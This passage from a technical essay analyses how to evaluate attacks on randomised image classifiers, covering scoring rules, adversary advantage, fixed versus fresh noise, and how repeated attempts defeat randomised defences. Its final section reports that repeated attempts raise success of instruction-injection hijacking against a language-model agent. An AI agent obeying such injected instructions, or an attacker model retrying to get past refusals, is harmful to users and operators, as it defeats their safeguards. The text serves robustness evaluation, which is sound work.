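The three rules agree if the classifier labels x correctly and the alteration doesn't change the true label. For a deterministic classifier, the prediction-change rule also has a sensible baseline, because C(x) always equals C(x) and so an adversary who alters nothing never scores.

For a randomised classifier C(x) and C(x) can differ, since each is a separate draw. Take a two-class problem and an unaltered image with misclassification probability p. The two labels disagree if the first draw is right and the second wrong, or the reverse, so the adversary scores with probability

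(1 − p)p + p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 this is 18%, almost twice the true error, and at p = 0.5 it is 50%. With more than two classes it can be higher for the same p, but not lower, because two wrong labels can also disagree with each other. Randomized Squeezing has an average error of 18.73% at δ = 0.05. If every unaltered CIFAR-10 photograph had that value of p, an adversary who altered nothing would score on at least 30% of its submissions.

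The rule also penalises good attacks. Write p for the misclassification probability of the starting image and p' for that of the altered one. With two classes, the submission scores with probability

p'(1 − p) + (1 − p')p = p' + p(1 − 2p').

The last term is positive when p' is below one half and negative when it is above. With p = 0.1, a useless sample with p' = 0.1 scores 18% of the time. A perfect sample with p' = 1 scores only 90% of the time, because one time in ten the classifier also mislabels the starting image and the two wrong labels match.

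Scoring the submission when C(x') ≠ f(x), where f(x) is the true label of the starting image, solves this problem. The submission then scores with probability exactly p', and the rule uses only one draw. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) uses this rule for both randomised and deterministic defences. Sharad and colleagues define an untargeted sample, earlier in their paper, as one that gets any label except the true one, so the rule in their game is probably a slip.

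Under the corrected rule, the adversary still scores with probability p by submitting the image unaltered. That is a real error, but the adversary did not cause it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some evaluators require the classifier to label x correctly to begin with. One correct label isn't enough to show this for a randomised classifier, so the evaluator could instead admit only starting images whose estimated p is below, say, 5%.

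A simpler remedy is to play the game a second time with unaltered images and report both success rates. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of what attackers know, combine the two rates into one score by squaring each and subtracting the second from the first. One attack they list fooled an ImageNet network on 95.56% of altered photographs, but the network also got 24.39% of unaltered ones wrong. This gives a score of 0.854, though the two percentages are easier to interpret.

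### What the adversary knows

EV-CSA models what the adversary knows by giving it a description of the classifier, which can be complete, partial or empty. Fenaux and Kerschbaum define a game with finer distinctions, in which the adversary has a separate oracle for each kind of information: the model, the training data, the training procedure and the defence. The defence oracle can reveal the method and its settings, the method alone, or a list of methods that the defender might be using. Against Randomized Squeezing, an adversary told only the method would know that the classifier adds noise and squeezes the image, but not the value of δ.

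Carlini and colleagues argue that an evaluator should assume the adversary knows everything about the defence except a small secret. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. They see no justification for testing against an attacker unaware of the defence, and call withstanding one a bare minimum. That criticism applies to the grey-box experiments on Randomized Squeezing, in which the adversary attacks the underlying network as if there were no noise. None of the 83 recent attack papers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected used any information about a defence either.

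Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much such information helps an attacker. They ran nine attacks against 181 models. Each attack built its samples on a substitute model, without querying the target, and then tried them on the target. On CIFAR-10, the defended targets had an average error of 12.28% without an attack. One of the stronger attacks raised it to 15.68% when the substitute was an ordinary model, and to 29.47% when the substitute was also defended. An evaluator who tested only with ordinary substitutes would have missed most of that increase.

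They also measured how much a defender loses by revealing whether its model has a defence. For each attack, they compared the error when both sides choose secretly with the error when the attacker knows the defender's choice. The attacker's knowledge raised the error in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. The increase is small because the attacker can guess the choice. In one ImageNet case, the defender's best secret strategy was to use a defended model 78% of the time, and the attacker's was to prepare for one 95% of the time. The error was 36.07% with secrecy and 36.41% without it.

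These experiments cover transferred samples and not randomised classifiers, so their figures don't apply to Randomized Squeezing. But the experiments suggest that secrecy about whether a defence exists protects very little, and that an attack prepared for a defence can do far more harm than one that ignores it.

### Queries, randomness and results

The 2020 game sets no limit on Classify queries, whereas in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game the oracle tracks how many queries the attacker has left. An evaluator should state this number even if it is infinite. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends also stating what a query returns, because probabilities for every class reveal more than a single label. But an attack can succeed with labels alone. Among the attacks on undefended ImageNet networks in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey, one that used only labels succeeded 99.49%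 of the time, compared with 95.56% to 100% for attacks that had access to the network's weights. This comparison is rough because the attacks used different distance measures.

The value of a query depends on when the classifier draws its randomness. It can draw a fresh key inside each oracle call, or draw one key before the adversary starts and keep it for both oracles. Suppose an adversary has ten altered photographs, each of which independently fools the classifier under 70% of keys. With N = 3 and no queries, all three submissions succeed with probability 0.7³, or 34%, whether the key is fresh or kept. If the adversary can also make ten Classify queries, one per photograph, the probability is still 34% against fresh keys. Against a kept key, the adversary sees which photographs work and submits three of those, so it succeeds whenever at least three of the ten work, which has probability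 99.8%.

In the kept-key case, hiding the results of the Attack oracle makes no difference, because the adversary can learn them in advance from Classify. Hiding them can matter if queries are scarce, and the evaluator should then check whether the real system hides them too. For example, the pirate streaming a boxing match will notice if the stream is cut off.

Carlini and colleagues require that anything a defender keeps secret be easy for the defender to replace and impossible for an adversary to extract by querying the system. They accept fresh randomness as a secret as long as the adversary knows its distribution. Their example of a bad secret is a single random vector that the defender adds to every output of a network, since an adversary can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

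### Refusing to answer

Some classifiers can decline to label a suspicious image. Feature squeezing, which Randomized Squeezing builds on, can do this by comparing the network's outputs for the original and squeezed images and rejecting the input if they differ too much. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) lists refusal as a possible variant of the game, and the evaluator has to decide how to score a refusal.

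EV-CSA has no rule for refusals, and treating "refused" as another label gives inconsistent results. A refusal counts as a failure for the adversary in a targeted attack, because it isn't the target label, but as a success in an untargeted attack, because it differs from the true label. If the classifier labels an altered image of a cat "lorry" on 40 of 100 draws, "cat" on 25 and refuses on 35, then p(x') is 0.4 if refusals count as failures and 0.75 if they count as successes.

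Fenaux and Kerschbaum count a refused input as a failure for the attacker, and *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) does the same in a game with a hidden key. This makes sense for a door lock with face recognition, which stays shut after a refusal, but less sense for a car that needs to classify a road sign.

If refusals count in the defender's favour, a classifier that refuses every image is perfectly secure. Cryptographers avoid this problem by pairing each security game with a requirement for how the system must behave when nobody is attacking it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies this practice to AI systems and calls the requirement completeness. To check completeness for an image classifier, the evaluator can also report the share of unaltered images that the classifier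 refuses and the share that it labels correctly.

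## Defining and computing the adversary's advantage

The adversary's advantage is the probability that its success rate in one play of the game reaches the threshold τ:

advantage = Pr[success rate ≥ τ].

Sharad and colleagues introduced this definition in the 2018 version of their paper. Computing the advantage uses the misclassification probabilities p₁, …, p_N of N samples and the smallest number of successes that reaches the threshold, K = ⌈τN⌉. With N = 25 and τ = 0.8, the adversary needs K = 20 successes.

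Against a deterministic classifier, the advantage is 1 if at least K of the samples fool it, and 0 otherwise. An attack that fools it on 24 of 25 samples has an advantage of 0 at τ = 1 and 1 at τ = 0.96.

### Computing the distribution of successes

If the classifier uses fresh randomness for every submission, the N results are independent. The number of successes then follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which extends the binomial distribution to trials with different success probabilities. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) gives the probability of exactly k successes as a sum over every possible set of k successful trials. For 20 successes in 25 submissions, that sum has 53,130 terms, each a product of 25 factors.

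A recursion gives the same answer with far less work. Add the samples one at a time, and let Qⱼ(k) be the probability of exactly k successes among the first j. There are two ways to have k successes after sample j. Either there were k − 1 before it and it succeeded, or there were already k and it failed. Therefore

Qⱼ(k) = pⱼ Qⱼ₋₁(k − 1) + (1 − pⱼ) Qⱼ₋₁(k),

starting from Q₀(0) = 1, with Qⱼ₋₁(−1) taken as 0. As *Uncertain Spatial Data Management* (2020) explains, the method keeps track of how many trials succeeded and forgets which ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo algorithms for agent-based models of disease transmission* (2021) derives the recursion in the other direction, starting from the last trial, and puts the cost at order N² operations. For N = 25 the whole calculation has 350 short steps.

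The altered photographs of the cat, dog and ship from the three-submission game had misclassification probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The recursion fills in one row per photograph:

| After | 0 successes | 1 success | 2 successes | 3 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (0.9) | 0.100 | 0.900 | | |
| Dog (0.7) | 0.030 | 0.340 | 0.630 | |
| Ship (0.6) | 0.012 | 0.154 | 0.456 | 0.378 |

The 0.340 in the second row, for example, is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9. The advantage is the sum of the entries in the last row for K or more successes. An adversary who needs two successes out of three has an advantage of 0.456 + 0.378 = 0.834.

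At the two extreme thresholds the sum reduces to a simple product. If every submission has to succeed (τ = 1), all N independent events must occur together:

advantage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N.

If one success is enough (τ = 1/N), the adversary loses only when every submission fails:

advantage = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

For the three photographs, the adversary gets at least one success with probability 0.988 and succeeds on all three with probability 0.378. The gap widens quickly as N grows. With 25 samples that each have p = 0.1, the adversary gets at least one success with probability 0.93 and succeeds on all 25 with probability 10⁻²⁵.

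Many papers report only the average misclassification probability, which limits the advantage but doesn't determine it. Tang and Tang review a theorem of Hoeffding that, for a given average probability, the number of successes is most spread out when all the probabilities are equal. A binomial calculation with the average therefore gives a lower bound on the advantage when K is no larger than the expected number of successes, and an upper bound when K exceeds that number by at least one. For example, if 25 samples have an average p of 0.9, the adversary expects 22.5 successes, and its advantage is at least 0.97 at K = 20 and at most 0.07 at K = 25.

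### The greedy adversary

Sharad and colleagues consider an adversary that attacks Randomized Squeezing, starting with a pool of adversarial samples. The adversary runs its own copy of the classifier many times on each sample to estimate that sample's p, then submits the N samples with the highest estimates. At τ = 1, its calculated advantage is the product of these N estimates.

Greedy methods often miss the best solution, but this one finds it if the estimates are correct. To see why, single out one submitted sample with misclassification probability p. The adversary wins if the other samples supply K successes on their own, or if they supply exactly K − 1 and this one succeeds too:

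advantage = Pr[others ≥ K] + p × Pr[others = K − 1].

Replacing a sample with one that has a higher p can only raise this sum. The N samples with the highest p are therefore the best choice at every threshold, so the adversary doesn't need to know τ. The adversary cannot improve the pool, which in the experiments held 100 grey-box samples per attack.

With N = 25 and τ = 1, the adversary's calculated advantage was 1 without noise. It fell to 0.55 at δ = 0.2, 0.10 at δ = 0.5 and 0.05 at δ = 0.8. Noise as large as 0.8 appears only in the tests on handwritten digits, so these figures presumably come from those tests. If the figures are taken at face value, the largest noise cut the adversary's chance of winning by a factor of 20.

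### What the N = 25 results imply for each sample

A product of 25 numbers can be small even when every one of them is close to 1. The 25th root of the product is the geometric mean of the 25 probabilities:

- δ = 0.2: 0.55^(1/25) = 0.976
- δ = 0.5: 0.10^(1/25) = 0.912
- δ = 0.8: 0.05^(1/25) = 0.887

Rounding in the published figures hardly affects these roots. An advantage anywhere between 0.095 and 0.105 gives a geometric mean between 0.910 and 0.914.

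The ordinary average of a set of numbers is never below its geometric mean, so by these estimates the classifier mislabelled at least 88.7% of the chosen samples on average at δ = 0.8. The adversary with an advantage of 0.05 therefore failed, on average, on fewer than three of its 25 submissions.

The next table shows how the advantage changes if the adversary may lose a few submissions. It assumes that all 25 samples have the same p, equal to the geometric mean.

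| Successes needed | τ | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 23 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 22 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

At δ = 0.5, allowing one failure more than triples the advantage, and allowing five raises it from 0.10 to 0.98.

The real samples surely had different success probabilities, which could only help the adversary. By a theorem in Tang and Tang, a Poisson-binomial count is at least as likely to reach any given number of successes as a binomial count with the same number of trials whose success probability is the geometric mean of the individual probabilities. Every entry below the first row is therefore a lower bound for any 25 probabilities with the same product. In an extreme case, 24 samples always succeed and one succeeds 10% of the time,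 so the product is still 0.10, but the adversary is certain to win at τ = 0.96.

### Should every submission have to succeed?

The low figures in the 2018 results depend on τ = 1. Sharad and colleagues justify this threshold by comparison with systems that allow only a few attempts at a PIN or password, but the comparison supports K = 1. So does their remark that a single error can already be a breach. A thief with three attempts at a PIN (N = 3) needs only one of them to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.912, the thief gets in with probability 1 − 0.088³, or 99.9%. Setting τ = 1 gives 0.912³, or 76%, which is the probability that all three attempts work. If the system allows just one attempt, the advantage is p under either threshold.

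Requiring every submission to succeed makes sense if one failure would expose the adversary. For example, an impostor might have to pass a face check on 25 consecutive days, with a guard who investigates every refusal. But noise also causes errors on honest inputs. One version of the defence classified 97.99% of unaltered digits correctly. A face check with that accuracy would refuse a legitimate user at least once in 25 days with probability 1 − 0.9799²⁵, or about 40%. The guard would soon have to tolerate occasional refusals, which would also help the impostor.

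The threshold also determines how the advantage changes as N grows. If every sample has p = 0.912, the advantage at τ = 1 falls from 0.10 for 25 samples to 0.01 for 50 and 0.0001 for 100. At τ = 0.8 it rises from 0.98 to more than 0.999, because with more submissions the success rate settles near 91%, which is above the threshold. Sharad and colleagues plot the advantage against N for colour photographs. At τ = 1 such a curve can never rise, because each additional sample multiplies the advantage by a probability, which is at most 1.

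This decline resembles a cryptographic guarantee, in which an adversary's chance of winning shrinks extremely fast as a security parameter grows. In the games that Keeler and Smyth describe, the security parameter is something like the length of a key, which the defender can increase. N, by contrast, is the number of times the adversary must succeed, so increasing it makes the task harder without making the classifier stronger.

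The right threshold τ depends on the application, and an evaluator may not know all the applications. If the evaluator publishes the individual estimates of p, a reader can run the recursion for any τ.

### How estimation errors compound

The evaluator never knows the true probabilities, so has to put estimates into the formula, which gives a "plug-in" advantage. At τ = 1 the relative errors in these estimates multiply. If every sample has p = 0.90, the true advantage for N = 25 is 0.072. Estimating p as 0.91 gives 0.095 and estimating it as 0.89 gives 0.054, so an error of one percentage point in p changes the advantage by about a quarter to a third.

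Random error in the estimates matters little if the adversary fixes its samples before estimating anything. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the product of independent unbiased estimates is itself unbiased. With 200 runs per sample and p = 0.90, the product's standard deviation is about 12% of its value, so the plug-in advantage would typically fall between 0.063 and 0.080.

Selecting samples by their estimates causes a much larger error. Suppose all 100 samples in the pool have p = 0.90, and the greedy adversary submits the 25 with the highest estimates from 200 runs each. The true advantage is still 0.072, whichever 25 it picks. But a single estimate has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, so the top quarter of the estimates will average nearly 0.927 by chance. The product of those 25 estimates is about 0.15, twice the true value.

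This bias applies to the published N = 25 results, so the adversary did somewhat worse than they indicate. In the most extreme case, where all the samples in the pool share one p, a reported advantage of 0.05 corresponds to p of about 0.856 and a true advantage of 0.02. Even then, the adversary would win with probability 0.86 at τ = 0.8, so correcting for the bias doesn't make the defence effective.

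Perfect records need particular care. Suppose the classifier mislabels each of 25 samples in all 200 runs. Every estimate is 1, and so is the plug-in advantage. From the confidence limit for a single sample, a perfect record over 200 runs is still compatible with p = 0.985, and 0.985²⁵ is only 0.69. Whether the advantage could really be that low depends on how the adversary found the samples:

- **Samples fixed in advance.** The runs amount to 200 complete plays, all of which the adversary won. If the true advantage were A, this would happen with probability A²⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives a lower limit of 0.985 for the advantage itself. For the advantage to be 0.69, all 25 samples would have had to be lucky at once.
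- **Samples picked for their perfect records.** A sample with p = 0.985 gets through 200 runs without a miss about 4.9% of the time. A pool of roughly 500 such samples would supply 25 perfect records by chance, and the true advantage would then be 0.69.

If every sample in a pool of 100, the size used in the experiments, had p = 0.993, we would expect 25 perfect records, and the true advantage would be 0.84. Scoring the chosen samples again on new draws removes the selection bias in all these cases.

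### Submissions that share a seed

The product formula requires independent results, so it matters that Randomized Squeezing picks a new key for each image. If an implementation instead chose one seed at the start of a play and restarted the random number generator from it for every image, each image would receive the same noise pattern. The misclassification probabilities and the average success rate wouldn't change, but the advantage could be much higher or lower.

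If an adversary has 25 samples with p = 0.912, and the same 8.8% of noise patterns make all of them fail, then either all 25 succeed or none do. The adversary's advantage at τ = 1 is 0.912, compared with 0.10 for independent draws. Sharing a seed cannot raise it further, because the 25 samples cannot all succeed more often than any one of them does.

Sharing noise across samples can also hurt the adversary. Suppose each of 25 samples has p = 0.96 and fails under a different 4% of the noise patterns, with no overlap. Exactly one sample then fails in every play. At τ = 1 the advantage is therefore 0, whereas independent draws would give 0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.36. At τ = 0.96 the adversary always wins.

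An evaluator who suspects dependence can count wins directly instead of using the product. Each column in the grid of repeated runs is one play, and the share of columns with at least K successes estimates the advantage. This works for any dependence between results within a column, as long as the columns are independent and the test system handles seeds as the deployed one does. Counting is less precise than the product. For 25 independent samples with p = 0.90, counting wins in 200 plays estimates the advantage of 0.072 with a standard deviation of 0.018, about twice that of the product.

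### Comparing a defence with no defence

An advantage describes one classifier, so to judge whether a defence helped, Sharad and colleagues proposed in 2018 to compare the adversary's advantages with and without it by taking their ratio. They call a defence ρ-effective if this ratio meets a limit set by ρ. The ratio depends on τ as strongly as the advantage does. For N = 25 and τ = 1, noise of δ = 0.8 changes the advantage by a factor of 20, but at τ = 0.8 the advantage is 1 without the noise and at least 0.94 with it.

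The ratio has another weakness when the undefended classifier is deterministic. The adversary's advantage against that classifier is then either 0 or 1, and the ratio is useless when the advantage is 0. Suppose an attack fools the undefended network on exactly 24 samples. With N = 25 and τ = 1, the advantage is 0. Any randomised defence that gives 25 samples a nonzero p raises the advantage above 0, so it appears worse than no defence even if it halves the average error.

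The 2020 version compares success rates instead. A defence is effective if the adversary's success rate is much smaller at the same distortion limit, or if the adversary needs a much larger distortion to achieve the same success rate. The paper doesn't say how much smaller or larger, so two evaluators can disagree about the same numbers. For a randomised classifier, the comparison also has to use the expected success rate. But this measure is harder to skew through the choice of threshold. For the 2018 results, it would compare a success rate of 100% without noise with one of at least 88.7% at δ = 0.8, and few people would call the second rate much smaller.

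### Subtracting the failures that happen anyway

In some cryptographic games, the adversary must cause a forbidden result, such as a fraudulent election count that passes verification (an example from Keeler and Smyth). An adversary that does nothing should almost never win such a game, so there is practically no baseline to subtract from an adversary's success probability. Fooling a classifier is similar, except that classifiers also make mistakes when nobody attacks them.

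The definition of Villa and colleagues allows for this by building on their completeness requirement. A system is complete at level a if its output is acceptable with probability at least a when there is no attack. (They write p for this level.) In the security game the adversary chooses one input and wins if the output is unacceptable, and its advantage is

Pr[adversary wins] − (1 − a).

For an image classifier, an acceptable output is the correct label. If the classifier mislabels unaltered cat photographs with probability 0.1 and a cat photograph altered by the adversary with probability 0.7, the adversary's advantage is the difference, 0.6.

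Subtracting the baseline credits the adversary only with the damage it adds, but it can also flatter a defence that damages the classifier. The accuracies that Sharad and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, with squeezing to 4 bits and averaged over 11 attacks, show the effect:

| | No noise | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Error under attack | 55.18% | 51.08% |
| Error on unaltered photographs | 6.89% | 18.73% |
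| Difference | 48.29 points | 32.35 points |

The difference between the error rate under attack and the error rate on ordinary photographs falls by 15.9 points. Only 4.1 of these come from fewer errors under attack, and the other 11.8 come from more errors on ordinary photographs. A classifier that guessed at random would score best on this measure, with a difference of zero.

The definition needs to specify the largest completeness level that holds before anyone applies it to a classifier. Completeness requires a probability of *at least* a, so a system that is complete at level 0.9 is also complete at level 0.8. Choosing 0.8 would lower the calculated advantage by 0.1 without any change to the system.

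The baseline also depends on who chooses the inputs when there is no attack. Villa and colleagues require completeness for every efficient algorithm that selects an input knowing the available data but not the model. Such an algorithm could train a substitute network on that data and use it to make adversarial samples. Taken literally, the baseline therefore already includes attacks that transfer from a substitute, and the advantage measures only what the adversary gains from further access. For an image classifier, the average error on unaltered images is a more useful baseline.

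The game allows one submission per play. To extend it to N submissions, an evaluator can take the adversary's probability of success and subtract the probability that N unaltered images reach the same threshold. At 97.99% accuracy, 25 unaltered digits produce at least one error 40% of the time. An adversary who needs a single success and always gets it would therefore have an advantage of 0.60. The subtraction makes no practical difference at τ = 1 because the chance that the classifier mislabels all 25 unaltered digits is close to zero.

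## When the attacker can try again

The 2020 game allows one attempt per starting image, but many real systems have no such limit. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter can easily upload the same file again after a refusal. If the filter draws fresh randomness each time, each upload gives the picture another chance of being accepted.

### The chance of at least one success

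Suppose the adversary submits one adversarial sample x' k times, and write p for p(x'). As with different samples, the adversary loses only if every attempt fails, which now has probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

Pr[at least one success] = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Attempts, k | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 41.0% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65.1% | 99.9% |
| 25 | 22.2% | 92.8% | over 99.99% |
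| 100 | 63.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The first success takes 1/p attempts on average. For small p, the adversary needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The exact number is 299 at p = 0.01 and 29 at p = 0.1.

The more attempts an adversary makes, the more it matters whether all of them must succeed or only one. Against a defence that holds every adversarial sample to p = 0.5, an adversary that must succeed on all 25 submissions has about a three in 100 million chance. One that needs only a single success has a 97% chance of getting it within five submissions of the same sample. Against Randomized Squeezing at its largest noise size, the chosen samples had a typical p of about 0.89, so submitting one of them twice would produce at least one success 98.7% of the time.

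Retries also increase the testing an evaluator needs. After 200 draws without an error, p could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, and at that value an adversary with 200 attempts succeeds 95% of the time. The bound is this weak because the 200 draws amount to only one trial of a 200-attempt attack. To show with the same confidence that 200 attempts succeed at most 5% of the time, the evaluator needs about 11,700 error-free draws.

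When p is below one half, a majority vote can keep retries from succeeding, but only if it uses enough draws. With two classes and p = 0.4, a vote over 101 draws is still wrong about 2% of the time, so an adversary who can request 100 fresh votes has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong result. With 1,001 draws per vote, the error falls below one in a billion and 100 retries would almost certainly fail, but the network must run 1,001 times for every image.

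### Fresh noise compared with a fixed seed

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for things their parents have refused. Their attacker submits the same input repeatedly, sees only the label each time, and needs one misclassification to succeed.

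They measured the effect on randomised smoothing with CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they classified 100,000 copies, each with different Gaussian noise. They then randomly divided the labels into groups of n and took the most common label in each group as one output of the defence. With n = 100, this gives 1,000 votes per image, and the share of correct votes estimates 1 − p. Raising that share to the power k estimates the probability that the defence classifies the image correctly on all k attempts.

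For comparison, they built a deterministic version that resets the random seed before every prediction, so it always adds the same n noise patterns and its accuracy doesn't change with the number of attempts. The randomised version's accuracy fell as the attempts increased, and ended up below the deterministic version's at every value of n they tried, including 100, which they give as the original defence's setting.

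This experiment used ordinary test images, not adversarial samples, so the failures came from images on which the vote was already close. The original defence can abstain when a vote is close, whereas this experiment always used the most common label. Abstaining would probably prevent many of the chance failures, but it would also reject some legitimate inputs.

Lucas and colleagues support the experiment with an inequality that they state too strongly. They say that (1 − p)ᵏ ≤ q is guaranteed for each image, where q is 1 if the classifier with the fixed seed labels the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The inequality is false for some seeds when an image has p = 0.1 and k = 10. For one seed in ten, the fixed version gets the image wrong, so q = 0, while the randomised version still survives ten attempts with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

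The inequality does hold on average over the choice of seed, because the average of q is 1 − p, and (1 − p)ᵏ is never larger than 1 − p. Before the defender picks a seed, the fixed version has a 90% chance of surviving ten attempts with this image, compared with 35% for fresh noise. The inequality still holds after averaging over many images, as the experiment does, so the mistake doesn't undermine the measured result.

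Even the corrected inequality assumes that the adversary's choice of x' doesn't depend on the seed. An adversary who knows the seed, or who can test many samples against it, will look for one that the classifier gets wrong with that seed, and that sample will then work every time.

### Attacking a classifier whose noise is fixed

Lucas and colleagues attacked fixed-seed versions of three defences with projected gradient descent (PGD) to find out how much holding the noise fixed helps such an adversary. PGD alters an image in many small steps, each making the classifier's output worse.

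For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions had the same accuracy under attack once the vote included about five noisy copies. For a defence that refines each image using an energy-based model (a network that also scores how natural an image looks), the two versions were almost identical. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the voting and the refinement, not from the unpredictability of the noise.

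DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, gave a less tidy result:

| Noise used by DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | 67% |
| Two patterns in alternation | 83% |
| Fresh noise | 88% |

Cycling through only three noise patterns matched using fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the fixed version keeps 76% of the original's robust accuracy, but the error also rises from 12% to 33%, which is a large increase to accept for resisting repeated attempts.

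It is unclear how much of that 21-point gap is real. A sample that fools two known noise patterns should be only somewhat harder to find than one that fools a single pattern, provided the attack takes both into account. But an attack that ignores the alternation uses one pattern to decide how to change the sample, and the result is then tested on the other. The jump from 67% to 83% therefore looks at least partly like a failure of the attack. Liu and colleagues later measured about 56% for DiffPure with fresh noise, using an attack suited to randomness. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but a figure below 67% suggests the 88% was too high.

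This difficulty is the second of their two arguments against randomness, since a deterministic classifier is easier to test. They demonstrate a brute-force check that lays a grid over a one- to six-dimensional slice of the space around an image and tries every point. If the grid finds adversarial samples that PGD misses, PGD is probably failing for technical reasons. They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that other researchers had already broken. A single run of PGD found adversarial samples for 63% of the images that any method could break, compared with 95% for the grid. On an undefended network, the figures were 92% and 98%. The grid covers a tiny part of the space, so it can expose a weak attack but cannot show that a classifier is robust.

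Fixing the seed also undermines the theoretical guarantee for randomised smoothing, which depends on estimating a vote over all possible noise. A few noise patterns known to the adversary no longer provide such an estimate. Lucas and colleagues found no practical loss from this with five or more copies, and they leave open how much keeping the seed secret would help.

### Storing enough random values

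A deterministic vote can have its own guarantee if it uses enough stored random values. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) analyse a procedure that draws t random values once, stores them, and then labels every image by a majority vote over those same t values.

Let A be the number of altered images that the adversary may choose from for each natural image. This number is finite because image files store pixel values in whole steps. Pick a margin η and a small failure probability β, and set

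t = (100/η²) × log(A/β).

The theorem bounds the share of natural images for which at least one allowed alteration fools the stored vote. With probability at least 1 − β over the stored values, this share is at most β plus the share of images for which some allowed alteration x' has p(x') ≥ ½ − η.

For a single altered image with p(x') below ½ − η, the probability that most of the t stored values give a wrong label shrinks exponentially as t grows. The probability that this happens for any of the A altered images is at most A times as large. Doubling t roughly squares the small probability for a single image, so t needs to grow only with the logarithm of A to keep the overall probability small.

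The vote is then correct on all the allowed alterations at once, so the guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows every stored value. An attacker cannot succeed on the images it covers by resubmitting the same input or a slightly altered one.

The theorem requires many runs of the network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at an L∞ limit of 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, so A is up to 17³⁰⁷². With η = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the formula gives about 87 million runs per image. For the cat photograph at a limit of 4/255, it gives 3.3 billion. The constant of 100 is larger than necessary, but a standard bound on votes still requires more than 400,000 runs for the CIFAR-10 image. The theorem also does not help with samples that already fool most draws.

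Ahmadi and colleagues tested a far smaller vote. They started from a defence that draws three-quarters of the filters in a network's first layer at random for each input. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and compared their vote with a vote over 30 fresh draws in the original defence. On CIFAR-10, the fixed networks' vote had 63.02% accuracy under PGD, and the vote over fresh draws had 62.49%. Under AutoAttack, the accuracies were 66.96% and 65.91%.

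These results show that a fixed vote can match a fresh one against the same attacks, which is useful if the adversary can retry. They are weaker evidence of robustness, because both classifiers were more accurate under AutoAttack than under plain PGD, and AutoAttack should lower accuracy further since it includes more powerful attacks. The experiment also departs from the theorem, as Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge, because each of the 11 networks learned to work with its own filters, and the small gains may come from that training.

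### Deriving the noise from the image

A defender could also keep the noise unpredictable but make it repeat whenever the input repeats. In Randomized Squeezing, the classifier could use a pseudo-random function to compute the seed for its generator from a secret key and the image. The same image always produces the same seed, but to anyone without the key, the seeds for different images look like independent random values.

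The adversary then gains nothing by resubmitting an identical file. But if it changes one pixel by 1/255, the function returns a completely new seed. The misclassification probability of the new image should be almost the same as before, so the adversary in effect gets another random draw. With k such variants, its chance of at least one success is again about 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Computing the seed from a coarser copy of the image doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the classifier rounds the 256 brightness steps down to 16 levels and uses only the rounded image to choose the seed. Most one-step changes then don't change the seed. But if the values are spread evenly, about one in 16 lies just below a boundary between levels, and raising it by one step changes the seed. The cat photograph has 150,528 values, so the adversary can choose from about 9,400 such changes, each of which produces a new seed.

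If the defender uses a single seed for all images, two nearly identical images receive the same noise and usually get the same label, so trivial changes gain the adversary little. It has to find images that really differ, but anything it learns about the seed from one image also helps it with the next. The defender must therefore choose whether to worry more about an adversary that retries with trivial changes or one that learns about the seed, or else limit the number of attempts directly. A limit of five attempts keeps the adversary's chance of success just under 5% at p = 0.01, but at p = 0.1 a single attempt already exceeds 5%.

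### Repeated attempts on language models

Retries also matter for language models, which usually pick each successive word at random from a set of likely ones and so can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Several organisations have published how often attacks succeed as the number of attempts grows. The results don't follow 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ with a single value of p, because cases differ in difficulty.

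*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, covers attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. CAISI tested an agent, a language model that uses software tools, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every case had p = 0.57, two attempts would bring the rate to 82% and 25 would bring it to practically 100%, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

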